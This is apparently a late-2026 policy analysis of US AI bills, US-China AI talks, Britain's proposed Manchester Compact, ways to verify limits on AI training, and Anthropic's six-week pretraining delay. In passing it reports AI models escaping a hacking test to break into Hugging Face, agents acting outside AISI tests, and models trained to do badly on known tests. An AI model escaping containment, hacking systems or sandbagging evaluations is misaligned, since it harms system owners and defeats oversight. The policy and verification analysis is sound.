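The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so under the FRONTIER Act a provisional order could have covered all of it. The secretary would not have had to publish that order, and courts could have reviewed it only on constitutional grounds. Anthropic would still have been better off under the act. It would have received the reasons in writing and normally a chance to fix the problem first, and the secretary would have had to publish the decision to lift the order.

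The bill would make this procedure the "exclusive means" of restricting a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk, even for the president. This is the most direct response in Congress to the charge of unwritten licensing, but it has two large gaps. First, officials could give a different reason for a restriction, such as keeping technology from foreigners. Second, the bill covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer, according to its cofounder Sam McCandlish. The president could still use export controls on models below that threshold.

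The bill would let officials raise that threshold but not lower it. Better algorithms may produce equally capable models with less computation. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, therefore wants officials to be able to move the threshold in either direction and to consider a model's test results too. He also notes that a company could avoid the strictest duties because it had no revenue yet, even if it spent far more than $10 billion.

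The AI Kill Switch Act mainly covers stopping a system that has already caused trouble, so it would do little to govern reviews before release. Its list of incidents does not include ways around a model's safeguards, the problem reported with Fable 5. Lieu said in August that hacks by rogue AI agents made the bill urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. Lawyers could argue about whether a test still counts as structured once the model has escaped from it.

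A company could ask the secretary to reconsider a shutdown order within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and if the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* pointed out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. For people who fear retaliation, this bill could make matters worse. Conner wants Congress to be able to overturn a restriction, but neither bill provides for that.

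None of these proposals was close to becoming law in the autumn. The Great American AI Act was still a draft, although the House Science Committee had approved a separate bill in June to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The AI Kill Switch Act appears not to have had a vote. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

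## Whether Washington and Beijing could accept common checks

Congress cannot make a Chinese company wait for a security review. Only Beijing can, and it would probably want something from Washington in return. The two governments talked about AI several times in 2026. By early December they had agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, but apparently had not agreed to jointly test, inspect or hold back any model.

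### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting. They gave up little by making it, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and the commitment included no way to verify compliance.

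After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the two AI powers should work together on developing and governing the technology. But in June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a New York audience that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead, and that China was willing to talk because America was in the lead. In September, two weeks before the next summit, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026).

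After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), which otherwise found no major breakthroughs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The name follows the Trump administration's habit of calling AI "super intelligence", so it does not mean the talks cover only AI far beyond human ability.

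Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account described in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). Trump accepted the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had given a similar reason in May for refusing to sign the first draft of his own executive order.

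In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". No senior American official appears to have gone further towards common checks in public. The offer was odd because Washington had still not published the framework it uses to review American models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides described the result differently. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records only Xi's view that the countries should coordinate against AI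 safety risks and keep AI under human control, and does not mention the agreement Bessent described.

Only one government has announced this commitment, so it is weaker than the one from Lima, even though the presidents may well have agreed to it in their meeting. Its wording is also vague. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and a drone choosing a single target would fall under the first description but perhaps not the second.

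Neither account mentions a formal session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials met the November deadline. The American rule on Chinese use of overseas chips took effect on the day the presidents met. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions could test how far relations would improve. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

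### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to widen these talks. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that he hopes to negotiate when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. It would commit countries to human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The prime minister's office added beneficial use as a fourth aim.

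According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, the leaders of AISI had just told Burnham in a letter that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently behaves as its developers intend. They also told him that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems.

The G20 is a sensible place to seek common checks, since America and China both belong to it. Britain would also bring expertise, because AISI has tested both countries' models. But neither government appears to have responded to the Compact by early December, and their earlier statements are discouraging. In September, Trump was rejecting the global AI rules that Burnham sought, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'*.

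China's foreign ministry said on 4 November that China would prefer to negotiate at the United Nations. It was objecting to a British warning that China was "highly likely" to use AI often in hacking by 2028. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said such claims would damage Britain's credibility on AI safety, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

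*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker. Beijing has reason to doubt that, because Britain tested Kimi K3 jointly with the American government, and the two are building an AI defence partnership. The principle of human control should be the easiest part of the Compact to agree on, since Xi and Bessent already describe it in almost the same words. Independent safety checks would be much harder to agree on, because somebody has to choose who carries them out.

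### The case for cooperating without trust

In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue for starting with limited safety cooperation. They think America can benefit from it without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing its own development.

AI agents can now write and run code, obtain passwords and act on other people's systems. When such an agent goes wrong, the damage can spread through software and supply chains that both countries use. Each government therefore has a selfish interest in the other containing its accidents quickly.

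Zhang and Du accept that cooperation is hard. A laboratory that slows down on its own may lose its edge, and one that reports a failure makes everyone else safer but faces the consequences alone. The report may also reveal weaknesses to attackers. Washington and Beijing likewise each fear falling behind. Zhang and Du conclude that the two countries can't slow the race but can still work together on the accidents it causes.

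This argument is persuasive for accidents, because a warning helps the recipient even if it distrusts the sender. It is less persuasive for dangers caused by speed. If a laboratory releases a badly tested model because a rival is close behind, better cooperation after an accident will not have prevented it. The argument also does not cover deliberate attacks, in which one country may intend to harm the other.

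Critics of cooperation have several reasonable objections, most obviously the risk of espionage. A Chinese official who learns how American testers make a model attack a network may also learn something about attacking networks. Questions can also reveal information, since a government that asks about one kind of failure may have just suffered it. The White House accuses Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, so American officials will not assume that Chinese visitors only want to talk about safety.

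*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examined this objection by asking whether each kind of joint research could advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. It found that verification methods and shared protocols were among the more suitable areas for cooperation. That supports exchanging rules for how to run a test, but not necessarily the hacking tasks used in it.

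Classification is a more practical problem, because the NSA could not give Beijing the American cyber benchmark and probably would not even discuss its contents. Any exchange would have to go through a civilian body such as CAISI and use tests the government is willing to publish. In China, no agency is clearly in charge of testing for dangerous abilities.

Unequal openness is another obstacle. American testers can download the best Chinese open models and examine them for as long as they like, but Chinese testers cannot download Claude or GPT, and Anthropic bans Chinese-owned companies from using its services. An equal exchange of access would therefore require American companies to give up much more than Chinese ones. China is more open in some other respects, since it publishes its test standard while Washington does not publish its framework.

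### How much trust each kind of check needs

The two governments could cooperate in ways that range from a telephone call to inspections of each other's data centres. The table lists four possibilities in order of how much trust they need, from least to most.

| Form of cooperation | What the countries would exchange | What it could reveal | How cheating could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | News that a model has caused serious harm or escaped control | Weak safeguards, or what the model was doing at the time | A victim traces an attack that nobody reported |
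| Shared test methods | Scoring rules, test budgets and safety precautions | What testers fear and what they cannot yet measure | Other testers cannot reproduce the results |
| Parallel reviews | Published results for each country's own models | A model's abilities and the reviewers' skill | The other country tests the same model |
| Verified limits | Records of chips, training runs or planned releases | Locations of data centres and training methods | Chip records, inspections, satellites or informants |

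#### Incident warnings

The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could not at first tell who was responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have suspected the NSA. A quick call from Washington could have explained what happened and helped the bank remove the intruders.

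The two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They would also need to define a serious incident. If the threshold is too low, the channel will fill with trivial reports, and if it is too high, a warning may come only after the damage has spread. Each government depends on its companies to report incidents quickly.

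The new channel could fail during a crisis, when both countries would need it most, because one side might refuse to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

It could also give spies an excuse. An agency caught inside a foreign network could say that a model had escaped from a test. The victim would struggle to disprove this without the model's logs, which the other country would be reluctant to share. A warning is therefore most believable when it arrives before the victim has noticed the intrusion, and officials should be more suspicious of later explanations.

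#### Shared test methods

Exchanging test methods would make each country's results easier for the other to interpret. Scores depend partly on the testers' computing budget, so two honest agencies could rate the same model very differently. If both countries agreed to state the budget, the tools and the number of attempts, they would remove some of that confusion without revealing any hacking tasks.

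Methods for running tests safely would be an even better place to start. AISI's own tests went wrong in 2026, when agents acted outside the tests. Chinese testers will presumably have similar accidents as their models improve. Instructions for keeping an agent inside a test network help prevent harm in both countries and are of little use to an attacker.

Cheating hardly matters here, because the recipient can try a method and see whether it works. A country could hold back its best methods, but the other would be no worse off. So Bessent's offer is less risky than it may sound to people who want a firm line on China, as long as officials don't share the test tasks themselves.

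#### Parallel reviews with published results

In a parallel review, each government would test its own companies' strongest models for the same dangers and publish the results. Neither would have to show the other an unreleased model. China would need to start testing widely for hacking ability, which its compulsory chatbot review does not do, and America would have to report on closed models in a way it has so far avoided.

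Governments and developers would be more tempted to cheat on test scores than on test methods. A government might publish a low score to protect a national champion from sanctions, or a high one to impress its rival. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test. American testers could catch a misreported score for an open Chinese model by repeating the test on the published weights.

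Chinese testers could not do the same for American models. They could test only the public version, with its refusals switched on, and only if the developer let them use it. A testing body that both sides accepted could examine the closed models with their safeguards off and confirm the main result. Such a body may be hard to find, since Beijing would probably object to Britain's testing body.

Rivals have let each other check sensitive results before. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each used their own instruments to measure an underground nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. The two governments wanted to test whether a method of estimating an explosion's size was reliable, and neither had to reveal how its bombs worked. A similar check on an AI model might confirm only whether it can complete a test attack that both sides have agreed on. Unlike the size of an explosion,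 that result could change, because a model that fails today may succeed next month with better tools.

#### Verified limits on training or release

Binding limits would need the most trust and the best checks. Limits on release are easier to verify than limits on training, because everyone can see when a company publishes weights or opens a model to customers. If the two countries agreed not to publish the weights of models above some level of hacking ability, others would notice a violation almost immediately. The hard parts would be testing models beforehand and noticing if a company quietly passed one to its country's armed forces.

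Beijing may soon learn of such releases in advance through the automatic licences in its draft export rules, and Chinese officials could share that notice with Washington. Sharing it would give defenders a fixed time to prepare, and China would give up little, since Moonshot already announces its models before publishing their weights.

Limits on training are much harder to check, because training happens inside buildings that outsiders cannot enter. Most proposals start with the chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Developers would keep a description of each training run, and inspectors would check whether the records on a sample of chips matched that description. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build a large hidden stock.

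Random checks can be quite effective. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 3,200 of them for a forbidden run. An inspector who checks 100 chips at random has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.032)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

of picking at least one that took part. The method fails if the company can forge the records or has chips that it never declared. Undeclared chips are a real worry, given the American accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

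Efficient training makes large runs harder to detect because they need fewer chips and less power. Nvidia's H200, the best chip that AsiaOne reports China could buy with a licence, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips for three months. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A run a tenth as large would need 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, and could fit unnoticed in part of an ordinary data centre.

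A treaty limit of 10²⁶ operations would already not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A lower limit would cover more models but would require inspectors to look for much smaller sites. A limit on training also would not cover improvements that developers make afterwards, such as giving a model better tools.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough assessment of these methods, is cautiously hopeful. It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor chips from outside, and approaches based on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several of them at once. But it also notes that many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested, and that the monitoring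 itself would need protection against abuse.

Whistleblowing might work better in the United States than in China, because an American engineer who reports a secret project risks a lawsuit, while a Chinese engineer who tells foreigners about one risks prison. Companies would also worry about inspections, because a record detailed enough to prove what a chip was doing might reveal valuable training methods. Critics of racing point out that some kinds of monitoring may weaken an agreement, so a partly working system might not be better than none.

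For these reasons, the two countries could not safely rely on a training limit in 2026. They could still work on monitoring technology together, since neither government would accept a device that only the other had designed.

### What one company's delay can do

A company can delay its own development without waiting for a treaty. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) He said Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

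Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Smaller-scale research continues during the training delay. These steps restrain the company earlier than the American review, which starts when a model is nearly ready to share with partners.

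The delay may still change very little. In December the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks. This is presumably partly because Anthropic's researchers keep working and its competitors do not stop.

The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so it may be well off. In July the forecasters called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). A low figure suits their case that much larger measures are necessary, although it could also make caution look pointless, which they would hardly want.

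If the figure is roughly right, a six-week pause by one company would shorten the American lead by two or three days, about 3% of the 93 days it stood at in early December. That weakens the common claims that such a pause would let China win the race and that it would give the world much more time before dangerous AI arrives. The pause's value would then depend mainly on what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Better protection for the model's weights, for example, could matter more than the delay itself.

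If the government ordered every American laboratory to stop training for six weeks, the delay would probably be longer and America would lose more of its lead. Amodei's decision therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of such an order. It is more relevant to a 30-day review of a finished model, which should delay development even less than a pause in training.

One-sided restraint can also show a rival that an agreement is possible. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. They had been negotiating for years, so the announcement was not the only cause. Kennedy's pledge was believable partly because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is very hard to hide.

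Beijing can see that Anthropic has not released a new model, but not whether it has started training one. Amodei is also unlikely to win China's trust. He wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that chip restrictions could determine whether America and its allies lead the world in AI or share the lead with China. That view is consistent with the delay, but a Chinese official may see an American company asking for caution while trying to keep China behind.

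An outside evaluator could make the delay more convincing by confirming when training began and what Anthropic had improved in the meantime. METR, which has already assessed Anthropic's research, could do this without revealing much. Chinese developers could offer similar confirmation, and Tencent has already let independent evaluators test its Hy4 model. Companies in both countries could therefore try a simple form of verification before their governments agree on one.
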